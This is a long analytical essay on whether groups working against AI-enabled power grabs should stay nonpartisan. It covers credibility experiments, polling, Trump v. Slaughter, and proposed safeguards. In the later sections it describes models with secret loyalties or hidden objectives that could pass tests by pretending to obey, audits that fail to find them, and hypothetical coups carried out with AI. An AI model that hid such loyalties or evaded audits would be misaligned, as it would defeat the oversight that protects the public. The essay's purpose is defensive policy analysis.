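A movement can also get a party label without seeking one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Being Nonpartisan* notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" on X. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, later reposted an article that portrayed the movement as left-wing and as using AI safety to censor conservatives. They had some basis for seeing a political lean, since the movement's best-known donors have publicly opposed Trump. If officials already regard effective altruists as opponents, staying neutral protects less, which is close to MacAskill's point about controversy. But Hegseth and Sacks don't speak for every Republican, and an open alliance with the Democrats would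 make their description of the movement much easier to believe.

### Access to every government

Nobody knows which party will be in power when the most important decisions about AI come up. Officials tend to hire and listen to people they don't regard as opponents. A movement that wants to be useful whoever wins should therefore avoid making enemies of either party.

In the United States, even very small donations to candidates can hurt a career in policy, because they are public. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* reports that several people in AI governance said colleagues had accidentally ruled themselves out of policy jobs by giving less than $10. These accounts are second-hand, and it is hard to know how often this happens. Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025) on the forum, thought people who might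 work in a Republican administration should think before giving to Democrats. But he thought the direct effects of a large donation far outweighed the effects on the donor's career for almost everyone.

Neutrality also rules out some routes into government. *Politics is an EA blindspot* points out that people often get jobs in an administration by working on the campaign that elected it, which somebody who stays nonpartisan can't do. If access is what matters, a movement might do better with both committed Republicans and committed Democrats than with people who have no party, so the argument may favour bipartisanship over nonpartisanship.

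This argument is also weaker for work on power grabs than for work on malaria. A president who wants to remove the checks on his power is unlikely to take advice on how to strengthen them. Access to the people around him could still be valuable, as the officials who resigned under Nixon showed. One forum user argued that it is worthwhile to have sympathetic people in office, even if each will probably make no difference, because one of them might be there in an emergency.

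Governments outside the United States matter too. Some of Moss's readers abroad were tired of hearing about American politics, and one didn't want the movement to encourage foreigners to interfere in any country's elections.

### A group that shares its errors

Moss saw agreement within the movement as a reason to act, concluding that opposing Trump wouldn't split it if nearly everyone in it already opposed him. In the 2019 EA Survey, fewer than 1% of respondents called themselves right-wing, and another 18% chose centre-right, libertarian or "other". In an informal poll in a Facebook group for effective altruists interested in politics, one of 82 voters supported Trump.

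But agreement is only strong evidence if people reach their views independently. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of getting a question right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow a newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right 60% of the time, however large the group. A commenter made this objection to Moss, arguing that young people in general opposed Trump, the movement was young, and most members picked up their politics from whatever appeared in their feeds.

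The 2024 EA Survey, with 2,078 respondents, found a similar lean to the left:

| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Left or centre-left | 70% |
| Centre | 11.9% |
| Libertarian | 7.3% |
| Right or centre-right | 4.5% |

For comparison, 26% of American adults placed themselves left of centre and 34% right of centre in YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* (2024). The comparison is rough because many effective altruists live outside the United States, and nobody knows how well the survey of them represents the movement.

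The same commenter worried that the lean could reinforce itself. Once people associate a group with an ideology, those who disagree leave, which strengthens the association. He knew of another online forum where this had happened in the opposite direction, and he believed most of its users were voting for Trump.

The survey gives weak evidence of such sorting. When its analysts tried to follow people from 2022 to 2024, about 85% of the 79 who had been right of centre did not reappear, compared with 75% of those who had been on the left or centre-left. Some of the missing people may have just skipped the survey or changed their email address. But 27% of the left-wing respondents the analysts could follow had moved to the centre-left, so the movement wasn't simply becoming more extreme.

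Fear can also keep people from voicing disagreement. One longstanding forum user wrote that he was afraid to say anything that might sound positive about Trump, even in private, and noted that no one had disputed the substance of the posts promoting Democrats. Moss responded by praising Trump for pressuring China without open hostilities and for handling North Korea better than Hillary Clinton probably would have. The user explained that the danger was being taken for a Trump supporter, and that nobody would suspect Moss of being one. A forum moderator answered that anyone could open an anonymous account, and that there might just be very few Trump supporters around.

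The movement's political uniformity is a flawed reason for silence, because silence doesn't correct the errors that uniformity causes. A grantmaker who distrusts Republicans will still distrust them if nobody mentions politics, and colleagues will have fewer chances to notice. Uniformity is a good reason for the movement not to treat its members' agreement as proof, and to ask informed conservatives what it is getting wrong, which requires talking about politics.

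### Moss's proposed panel

Moss wanted the movement to decide case by case whether to engage in politics, rather than follow a general rule against it. An independent panel, with the open or tacit blessing of the movement's leaders, would review candidates, ballot initiatives and other political opportunities around the world. It would consider how well each one fitted the movement's priorities, how different the world would be if the campaign succeeded, how badly support could backfire, and whether there were good ways to help. Members might then vote to approve or veto the panel's choices. Moss modelled this on how funders assess grants, and pointed out that effective altruists had already run for office, promoted a different voting system and backed a Swiss ballot initiative on aid.

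The moderator replied that the movement had no official process of this kind for anything. Even its grant funds were just a few experienced people asking others to trust their judgement. Anyone could start reviewing candidates, and he would trust the reviewers more if their usual verdict was to support nobody. Moss agreed that the bar should be fairly high. Another commenter suggested holding back if more than a fixed share of members objected, and guessed that the threshold should be between 10% and 30%. He also distinguished candidates from ballot initiatives, since an initiative on aid or animal welfare does one thing, while a candidate brings a party and many other positions.

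An official panel would worsen the problem of capture, because people would associate its endorsements with everyone in the movement, including those who had voted against them. A vote among members would also repeat the shared errors that worried Moss's critics. Independent reviewers who spoke only for themselves would avoid much of both problems, but in the United States they would have to work outside a 501(c)(3) charity.

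### The costs of keeping quiet

Five years after Moss, *Politics is an EA blindspot* made a more moderate case against silence on politics. It argued that the US government was probably the most consequential actor in the world for any of the movement's causes, yet effective altruists hardly discussed it in public. Prominent members discussed politics privately, but newcomers couldn't hear those conversations and would conclude either that politics didn't matter or that the movement had missed something obvious.

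The writer listed several other drawbacks. People censor themselves, and readers notice when somebody isn't being candid. The essay is a small example, as the writer calls individual politicians the most important people in AI governance but declines to name them. The writer also said that hardly any funders support research that has to be political, partly because charities can't take sides in elections. Organisations that do analyse politics rarely share the results, so nobody can build on them. Some people also act as if the US government still behaved much as it did under Biden, only somewhat more Republican.

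The main evidence for poor forecasting is that, according to the essay, most people in the movement were surprised when DOGE, the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, cut US foreign aid in 2025. The essay says this was probably the biggest event in global health this decade. Readers disagreed about what a better forecast would have achieved. One doubted that winning over more members of Congress would have helped stop the cuts. Another answered that aid groups could at least have prepared, and might have kept more of PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, running. The cuts show that political events can overwhelm years of charitable work, but it is less clear that public discussion would have led to better predictions.

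Despite all this, the writer concluded that most of the community should stay largely nonpartisan. A few people should analyse politics openly, name names, and make clear that they speak for themselves. Some should work directly with each party, and organisations should commission research for their own use. In the comments, someone proposed a quota to keep the forum balanced. If 80% of members favoured one party, the other 20% would have to post four times as often. Others saw no way to apply the quota once animal welfare, AI and global health had all become party issues.

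The Center for Reducing Suffering also defends nonpartisanship, by which it means not identifying with a political tribe. In its view, a nonpartisan group need not be centrist, unprincipled or afraid of strong positions. It can argue forcefully for its cause while avoiding stories about the evils of capitalism or the collapse of civilisation, which attract some people and drive others away. People of every party care about preventing cruelty and protecting the vulnerable, and groups with different values can often get more of what they want by trading than by fighting.

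This answers some of the complaints about silence, because a group can be nonpartisan in this sense and still publish blunt research on a government. The Center for Reducing Suffering also says there are views a movement shouldn't tolerate, such as those of fanatics bent on domination. Somebody who used AI to take unchecked power would seem to fit that description. But the essay has no test for whether a particular politician fits it, and the politician's supporters would probably call the decision partisan however carefully the group made it.

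## Evidence on whether taking sides costs credibility

One argument for staying out of party politics assumes that a group that takes sides loses the trust of the other side. Researchers have tested this with scientists and a scientific journal. When the journal endorsed a presidential candidate, it lost a lot of trust among his opponent's supporters. Scientists who argued for a policy usually lost no noticeable credibility, but those whose posts revealed a party loyalty became less credible, mainly to people of the other party.

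### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

Before the 2020 election, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how people reacted to learning of the endorsement. The experiment ran online in July and August 2021 with 4,260 American adults, and the analysis left out the 9% who preferred neither Biden nor Trump. Half the participants read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Both groups read a reminder that *Nature* is one of the world's most prestigious journals.

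Zhang then asked how much people trusted *Nature* to be well informed and unbiased, and measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in the journal's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, both large effects. Trump supporters rated *Nature*'s knowledge 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did in the group that read about the design, and about 1.35 lower in the group that read about the endorsement. Among Biden supporters, reading about the endorsement raised trust in the journal's knowledge by only 0.11, and trust in its impartiality didn't clearly change.

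Reading about the endorsement also affected which articles people chose. Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading in the United States at the time, so people had a practical reason to want good information.

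Zhang asked which candidate would have handled the pandemic better and which made better use of science, and found that *Nature*'s endorsement did not clearly change people's answers. The timing weakens this as evidence against endorsements, because the election had been over for months and few people still had a reason to reconsider.

*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed Zhang's data with other statistical methods and confirmed that Trump supporters lost trust in *Nature*. Zhang had also found that Trump supporters trusted American scientists in general slightly less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, but the reanalysis found weaker evidence for this. The reanalysis used no new data, so it doesn't show whether the effect would appear again in other people.

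The loss of trust depended heavily on what people had expected. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who had been sure it had made one. An organisation with a reputation for neutrality may therefore lose the most trust by taking sides. This gives some support to MacAskill's view that more controversy does less harm to a movement that is already controversial, although even the Trump supporters who had expected an endorsement trusted *Nature* less after reading about it.

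Participants answered right after reading the message, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts. It also can't show how much trust *Nature* lost in 2020, since many Americans may never have heard about the endorsement.

### A climate scientist who argued for policies

Most advocacy groups argue for policies and never endorse a candidate. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University studied this milder kind of advocacy in an experiment in the summer of 2014, published in 2017. Over 1,200 American adults read a biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and a Facebook post by him. The posts covered six levels of advocacy, according to Eos, a science magazine. At the lowest level, Wilson reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. At higher levels, he called for action on climate change in general, for limits on emissions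 from coal power plants, or for more nuclear power plants.

Readers found Wilson about as credible when he called for action or for limits on coal plants as when he described new evidence. Their opinion of the scientific community didn't noticeably change either. Only his call for nuclear power lowered his credibility, and Eos describes the drop as slight. The researchers thought people might be reacting to that policy, and that advocacy itself did little harm.

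This is encouraging for a group that wants to limit military AI or ban secret loyalties, but the study tested only mild advocacy. Readers considered all of Wilson's posts more scientific than political, and none was openly partisan. Conservatives found him less credible whether he advocated anything or not, so the readers most likely to object may already have distrusted him. Eos also notes that people might have reacted differently to an institution than to an individual.

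### Scientists who reveal a party loyalty

Many academics make their politics public without endorsing anyone. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) examined the Twitter posts of nearly 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. It found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users.

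They then asked 1,704 Americans to rate five invented scientists from 0 to 10. Each profile listed randomly chosen details, such as the scientist's field and university, followed by a Twitter biography and a real tweet that suggested a political position. The table compares the credibility of the four partisan scientists with that of the neutral one.

| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democrats | Republicans |
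|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The neutral scientist did best overall, and scientists did worse the stronger their views were. People were also 42% less willing to read an opinion piece by the strong Republican than one by the neutral scientist, and 11% less willing to read one by the strong Democrat. A new sample of about 2,000 people gave nearly the same results.

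These results don't show that Republican views damage a scientist's credibility more than Democratic views do. The researchers used only one biography and one tweet for each position, so people may have objected to something particular in the strong Republican's tweet. Their sample also had more Democrats (940) than Republicans (745).

In a further task, the same respondents each saw the profile of one economist, who had tweeted about either a paper in economic theory or a study showing that hostile policies harm migrants' health. Some versions of the profile with the migrant-health tweet also described the economist as an "advocate for equality" or a "proud patriot" in the biography.

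Republicans found the economist 12% less credible when the tweet was about migrants, even if the biography had no political content. For them, the left-leaning label lowered credibility by about another 5%, while the right-leaning label raised it by about 5%. Democrats found the economist 8.6% more credible for tweeting about the migrant study, but the "patriot" label eliminated that increase.

A research group that studies democratic decline could follow every rule of nonpartisanship and still lose credibility with a president's supporters just because they dislike its findings. The partial recovery under the right-leaning label suggests that such a group might persuade more Republicans if some of its authors were openly conservative, which would be an argument for bipartisanship over silence. But the recovery was small, and the experiment used only one study on one topic.

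Scientists also seem to overestimate how much credibility they lose by sharing their politics. Alabrese and colleagues told 128 scientists how much people trusted peers who kept their politics off social media, and asked them to guess the figure for peers who didn't. On average they expected trust to be 30% lower, but in the experiment it was 16.6% lower. Some researchers may be keeping quiet to avoid a loss about half as large as they expect.

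### Why the results differ

Wilson recommended a policy, the tweeting academics showed which party they preferred, and *Nature* told people how to vote. Zhang thinks these differences explain why *Nature* lost credibility and Wilson mostly didn't. On this view, scientists risk more credibility when they recommend policies than when they describe facts, and more still when they recommend a political tactic such as voting for someone.

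People also learn different things from policy advocacy and from endorsements. A Republican can disagree with a scientist about coal plants and still believe her measurements. But if a journal endorses the Democratic candidate, he learns that its editors wanted his side to lose, which gives him some reason to doubt what they publish on other disputed subjects. Someone who can't check a source directly may reasonably judge it partly by how well it fits what he already believes.

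The acts may not fully explain the different results, because the experiments differed in other ways. *Nature* is a famous institution, while the scientists in the other two studies were invented. Kotcher ran his experiment before Trump became a presidential candidate, and Zhang ran the *Nature* experiment after a bitter election during a pandemic. The researchers also reported their effects in different units, so their numbers cannot be used to judge whether an endorsement damages credibility more than a partisan tweet.

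A group that studies AI-enabled coups might want to publish a report criticising a named president for weakening the courts, without telling anyone how to vote. None of these experiments tested that directly. Zhang leaves open whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticising the Trump administration without endorsing Biden. The reaction to the migrant study suggests that the group would lose some credibility among the president's supporters. The group would probably lose less than if it endorsed his opponent, because readers would have weaker evidence that it wanted him to lose, but this is a guess.

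In *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, Hyde argues from experiments of this kind that scientific institutions should stay out of politics except in rare cases. This advice is sensible for a journal whose readers want reliable information about vaccines, but less convincing for an organisation that exists to stop people seizing power, because staying out of politics may mean giving up part of its work.

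### Whether officials would react the same way

AI policy groups depend heavily on the trust of officials and legislators, which none of these experiments measured. An official usually knows much more about a group than a survey participant who has just read a paragraph, and may have found its advice useful for years, so a single endorsement might matter less to him. But he works for politicians whom the group may have opposed, and being seen with it could hurt him even if he admires its research. The second-hand stories about people who lost AI policy jobs over tiny donations suggest that political associations can outweigh expertise.

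Alabrese and colleagues tested one group of professionals, showing 135 journalists from several countries three scientists whose biographies marked them as neutral, strongly Republican or strongly Democratic. The journalists rated the Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist. They rated the Democrat only 5% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 62% of the journalists were liberals, and the conservatives rated the Democrat 18% to 28% lower, depending on the question. Journalists judge sources for a living and still reacted strongly to party labels, so it is reasonable to expect many officials to do the same.

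### How far AI has become a party issue

Officials also answer to voters, so they have reason to care whether AI safety looks like one party's cause. Few people have firm opinions about how a government should test AI systems, so many take their lead from politicians they like or dislike. If Republican voters see almost only Democrats demanding new rules, they may turn against the rules without having thought much about them. Moss's critics feared that effective altruists would cause this by joining one side.

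In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. In earlier years Democrats had been somewhat less worried than Republicans, according to Tech Brew (2025).

Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about whom to trust. In another Pew survey, from March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew asked a similar question in February 2026 and titled its chart *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The most likely explanation is that people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it, and Trump had returned to office in January 2025.

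Later polls are mixed. Voters of the two parties gave almost the same answers when the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked about particular safety rules, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). The parties were further apart in a survey on government action that ScienceBlog described. They also differed in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. The table paraphrases the questions.

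| When and who | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, US adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| 2026, US voters | Safety tests before release should be mandatory | 72% | 72% |
| 2026, US voters | Nobody should build AI until it is controllable | 84% | 83% |
| 2026, Americans | The government has done too little about AI | 77% | 53% |
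| October 2026, Americans | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| October 2026, Americans | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 40% | 24% |
| 7–15 October 2026, Georgia likely voters | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% |

The gap between the parties has probably grown since mid-2025, with Democrats now the more worried, but these polls can't prove it because their questions and respondents differed. Wording makes a large difference. Hardly anyone opposes safety tests, while answers about whether the government should do more also reflect people's feelings about government in general. Even broad questions don't always divide the parties. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports equal support among Democrats and Republicans for strict regulation. The October polls also came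 just before the midterm elections, when party feeling is likely to be stronger than usual.

Politicians have started to give voters clearer signals on AI. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. In September 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. That gives Democrats a reason to campaign on the issue and Republicans a reason to treat it as a Democratic one.

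The two parties also want different things from AI policy. In a Politico poll that month, 63% of Americans said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that many people, especially Trump's voters, also wanted to stay ahead of other countries, including China. In a Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered voters in May, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

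Republican voters are still far from hostile to regulation, as the Georgia result shows. Whether they listen to a group may depend on how it describes concentrated power. In the October national poll, 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. The parties were closer on the risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which 68% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans rated as high. Hadshar's account of extreme power concentration includes both great wealth and the public's loss of understanding, and a group that wants Republican support might do better to begin with the loss of understanding.

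## General safeguards against power grabs, or naming the likely offender

A group that words its reports with Republican readers in mind still has to decide whether to discuss the president. The argument that it must do so, and that effective altruists therefore can't work on this cause and stay neutral, has four premises:

1. Heads of government are among the people who could use AI to take unchecked power.
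2. The risk depends on who holds office and how strong the checks on that person are.
3. Good work on the problem must therefore assess the office-holder and the checks.
4. In a country with two main parties, such an assessment helps one party and hurts the other.

Few people would deny that heads of government could misuse AI, but a group might choose to work only on AI companies. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties. Such a group would soon face political questions anyway, because governments are the main check on companies. In one of Davidson and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company, and the chief executive has his robots build an army of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. In another, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking tools takes over the military's robots and disbands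 the legislature. Giving the government more control over AI makes a coup by a chief executive harder but could help a president stage one.

It is less clear how much the risk depends on who holds office. Davidson and colleagues think a person who seizes power will most plausibly start out wanting much less of it, and they suspect many would act only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, the opportunity matters more than the person, and nobody knows who will be president when one arises. But people surely differ in how they respond to temptation, and Davidson's 10% estimate included a guess about whether a leader would try. The strength of the courts and the legislature matters whoever is in office.

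Not all good work on safeguards requires assessing the office-holder. An engineer can test AI for hidden loyalties without having an opinion of the president. But someone still has to decide which safeguards to develop first, and a researcher who advises on whether the United States should merge its AI companies into one government project needs a view on how well Congress and the courts could supervise it. If she keeps that view private, nobody else can check it.

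The claim about helping one party is right about the work's effects but not about the reasons for it. Researchers who apply the same test to presidents of both parties may embarrass one party now and the other after the next election. They may still lose support in the president's party, so part of this work does conflict with bipartisanship and with silence about politics. But the argument doesn't establish any conflict with nonpartisanship or with staying out of elections.

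### How the safeguards would work

The main answer to the argument is to propose general safeguards, meaning rules that limit whoever holds an office or controls an AI system. Davidson and colleagues recommend several, and a group can support all of them without naming any politician.

One general safeguard is to build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. The developer would put this rule in the system's "model spec", a document that describes how the system should behave, and train the system to follow it. Several independent teams would then try to get the system to help with a coup. They might find situations the document doesn't cover, flaws in the training, or ways a clever user can get around the rule. The developer would also keep records of requests and review them later, since requests that look harmless individually can form a worrying pattern.

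Reviewing records later doesn't help if a weapon has already carried out an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues therefore oppose using AI systems in the military until the systems are far more reliable. More tentatively, they suggest a rule that AI weapons must never fire on a country's own citizens.

A system with a secret loyalty might pass all these tests by pretending to obey, so auditors would also need to look for hidden objectives. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The teams that could see the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors therefore need access to the data, and ideally to the code and records behind it. Developers can also make a secret loyalty harder to insert by dividing the work between teams and having several people review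 all the code. After training, they can store a digital fingerprint of the model, which would no longer match if anyone tampered with the model.

Audits may still fail if one company is far ahead of everyone else, because it could be better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors are at finding one.

The aim for military AI is to prevent any one person from commanding enough machines to carry out a coup. An army could put small groups of robots under many junior officers, so that a general would need other people's cooperation. Or it could require several senior officials to approve any order to a large force, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Each machine would also have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement.

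Buying from several suppliers also helps, because one supplier's disloyal robots would be too few to take over. This protection disappears if all the suppliers use the same company's AI to design their robots, since a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to every robot. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the suppliers to use AI from different developers. For similar reasons, they oppose a single national AI project unless other dangers make it necessary, though they accept that such a project might reduce the pressure to race and make it harder for foreign spies to steal the AI.

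Legislatures and courts can't check a government's use of AI if they know nothing about it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to tell officials and legislators from all the major parties what their systems can do, what rules the systems follow and who is using them. They also want people outside the executive to have AI advisers as good as the president's. Otherwise members of Congress might have to oppose a president who has, in effect, thousands of brilliant lawyers and strategists. If a country set up a single national project, they would have legislative committees and courts oversee it.

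All of this takes time and money. Davidson and colleagues expect rules that slow people down too much to be harder to introduce and easier for an ambitious leader to abolish.

### Why each party might want them

A party that may lose the next election has a reason to limit the powers of office. Davidson and colleagues frame this as a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. They think even very powerful leaders would want protection against AI-enabled coups if they were behind such a veil.

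A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose a party would gain an amount G if its own president had unchecked power and lose an amount L if its rival's president did, and that p is its chance of holding the presidency when the technology arrives. The party does better with safeguards if

(1 − p) × L > p × G

A party with even odds of winning would want safeguards if L were larger than G, but a party that is 90% sure of winning would want them only if L were more than nine times G. L might well be that large, since a ruler with a loyal AI workforce might never have to give up power. G is also smaller than it looks. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, so most politicians in his own party would have little to gain from helping him.

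The calculation works less well for a sitting president, who already knows who holds the office. It also assumes that parties think ahead. Polls suggest that Americans trust the government to regulate AI more when their own party runs it, so each party may want strict limits only while it is out of power. Laws that take effect after the next presidential election might reduce these problems, because neither party could be sure whom the laws would bind.

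### Safeguards that a president can remove

Officials may be able to remove the safeguards that limit them. Hadshar warns of this, and Davidson and colleagues call it a real risk, but they reply that a government can't on its own change a supplier's terms of service, and that people who benefit from a safeguard will defend it. They also argue that a safeguard can work even if a determined leader could remove it, because many leaders would never think of seizing power unless they already had the means.

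The last of these replies is the most persuasive. A government that dislikes one supplier's terms can cancel the contract and buy from a less demanding company, so contracts work only if all the good suppliers insist on similar terms. Laws are more durable, since a president can't repeal one alone, but he can enforce it weakly, or disobey it and argue in court that it is unconstitutional.

Proposing general safeguards reduces how often a group has to name an offender, but doesn't guarantee that it will never have to. Suppose a group campaigned for a rule requiring three officials to approve orders to military robots, and a president abolished the rule. The group could hardly keep quiet without giving up its proposal, and any useful criticism would have to mention the president.

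Such criticism would matter most if it changed the minds of the president's own voters. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested whether Americans would punish candidates they otherwise liked for undemocratic behaviour. A nationally representative sample chose between candidates, some of whom took positions that violated key democratic principles. Unlike ordinary surveys, which ask only whether people agree with statements about democracy, the experiment could make voters choose between democratic principles and the party or policies they preferred. Only a small fraction put democratic principles first.

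That fraction was smaller among people with strong party loyalties or extreme policy views, and when the candidates' platforms were further apart. Graham and Svolik also examined a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for the U.S. House. In Yale's press release, *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik said that if so few voters punish their own side in one of the world's oldest democracies, it is no surprise that voters failed to stop aspiring autocrats in Turkey, Hungary and Venezuela.

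This makes naming an offender less likely to change many votes, and favours safeguards that don't depend on public anger, such as an off-switch or a rule that several people must approve an order. But a small fraction of voters can decide a close election, and judges, officers and legislators may pay attention to criticism that most voters ignore.

The results also give campaigners a reason to keep AI safeguards from becoming a party issue. If strong party loyalty leads people to excuse their own side, a more partisan debate would leave fewer people willing to defend the safeguards. The link between loyalty and excusing one's own side doesn't prove that one causes the other, though, because strong partisans may differ from other people in many ways.

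### What counts as executive overreach

Even a neutral group would struggle to say when a president has gone too far, because Americans disagree about what a president may do. One example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress set up the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. A president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court unanimously upheld that rule in 1935.

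In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these faults. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution gave him the power to remove them. Slaughter, whom Trump had first nominated in 2018, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled the 1935 decision.

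Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, saw the president's control as a form of democratic accountability. If one elected person runs the executive branch, voters know whom to blame. Officials the president can't dismiss don't answer to him, and so don't answer to the people who elected him. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are independent, since they often follow the wishes of Congress.

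Justice Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good as well as on who won the last election. She argued that protection from dismissal helped stop presidents from using agencies to punish enemies and reward allies. Without it, requiring seats for both parties means little, in her view, because a president can fire everyone from the other party, as had just happened at the FTC.

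People on both sides of the case fear concentrated power. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to write rules and judge cases, perhaps because it thought no president would control them. Now the president would have those powers too. A business that had lost favour at the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution begun by a third. Gorsuch wanted the courts to return the lawmaking powers to Congress and the judicial powers to judges. A group worried about AI-enabled coups could support this without criticising Trump's dismissal of Slaughter.

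AI makes selective enforcement of the law a more serious threat. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could use these powers fully and enforce the rules mainly against his opponents. Some of this might be legal, so an AI system that refused only illegal orders wouldn't prevent it.

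An AI system can also have trouble determining what is legal. Suppose the FTC had used an AI system to control access to its offices in March 2025, and the president had ordered it to lock Slaughter out. Refusing would have obstructed a dismissal that the Supreme Court later upheld, but obeying would have meant ignoring a law that the Court had upheld ninety years earlier and never struck down.

Davidson and colleagues see problems with every way of settling unclear cases. An AI system that follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives those people too much power. If it always defers to a court or committee, the members could use it to seize power. If it interprets the rules on its own, it may exploit unforeseen loopholes. Their firmest recommendation is to test systems on as many such cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

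Another possible rule is for the system to follow whatever court order is in force. It would then have readmitted Slaughter when a district court reinstated her, and shut her out again when the Supreme Court suspended that order. This rule treats presidents of both parties alike, but it relies on the courts remaining independent.

The ruling also limits which safeguards Congress can create. An obvious proposal would be a commission to oversee AI whose members the president couldn't dismiss at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can't give members that protection if the commission issues binding rules, judges cases or sues in the government's name. On the same day, the Court upheld such protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its distinct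 history, which a new AI commission would lack. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that a narrow ruling, about a governor who hadn't had a chance to argue her case before Trump fired her.

Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before an agency acts, or a majority large enough that someone from the minority party has to agree. The FTC had only two members by the time of the ruling, so a rule requiring three would have stopped it from acting. Such a rule would prevent a president from misusing an AI commission after firing his opponents. But it would also stop the commission from restraining AI companies, which a president or chief executive might welcome.

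Commentators' choice of words shows how easy it is to take a side on the case. The ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, described the dismissals as part of a campaign to replace perceived liberals with "loyalists". Smith (2026), in an article also titled *Trump v. Slaughter*, called Slaughter a "Democrat operative" and stressed that the power to dismiss officials belongs to any president. The ruling's effect is less disputed. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Trump praising the decision for "greatly increasing Presidential Power". A neutral group can therefore say that presidents now have more control over agencies and discuss how AI could increase that control further. If it calls the ruling a blow to democracy, it takes a side in the dispute between Roberts and Sotomayor and should at least explain why it rejects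 the other.

### Conservative fears about AI

Many conservatives worry more about ideological control through AI than about presidential power. AI companies decide how their systems answer political and moral questions. If most people came to rely on those answers, a few employees with liberal views could influence what the public believes. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" reflected this fear, as did the charge of censorship in the article that David Sacks reposted.

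These fears fit Hadshar's concern that the public could lose the ability to understand what is going on. The danger doesn't depend on which ideology the system promotes. Davidson and colleagues also mention that somebody might seize power to advance an ideology.

Some of their safeguards would help. They want AI systems to be truthful and never to influence people in hidden ways, and they would forbid government AI to serve a party's interests. They also want everyone to be able to read the model spec of any system they use. A conservative who suspects that a chatbot leans left could then check what its makers told it to do, although the spec wouldn't reveal an unintended bias.

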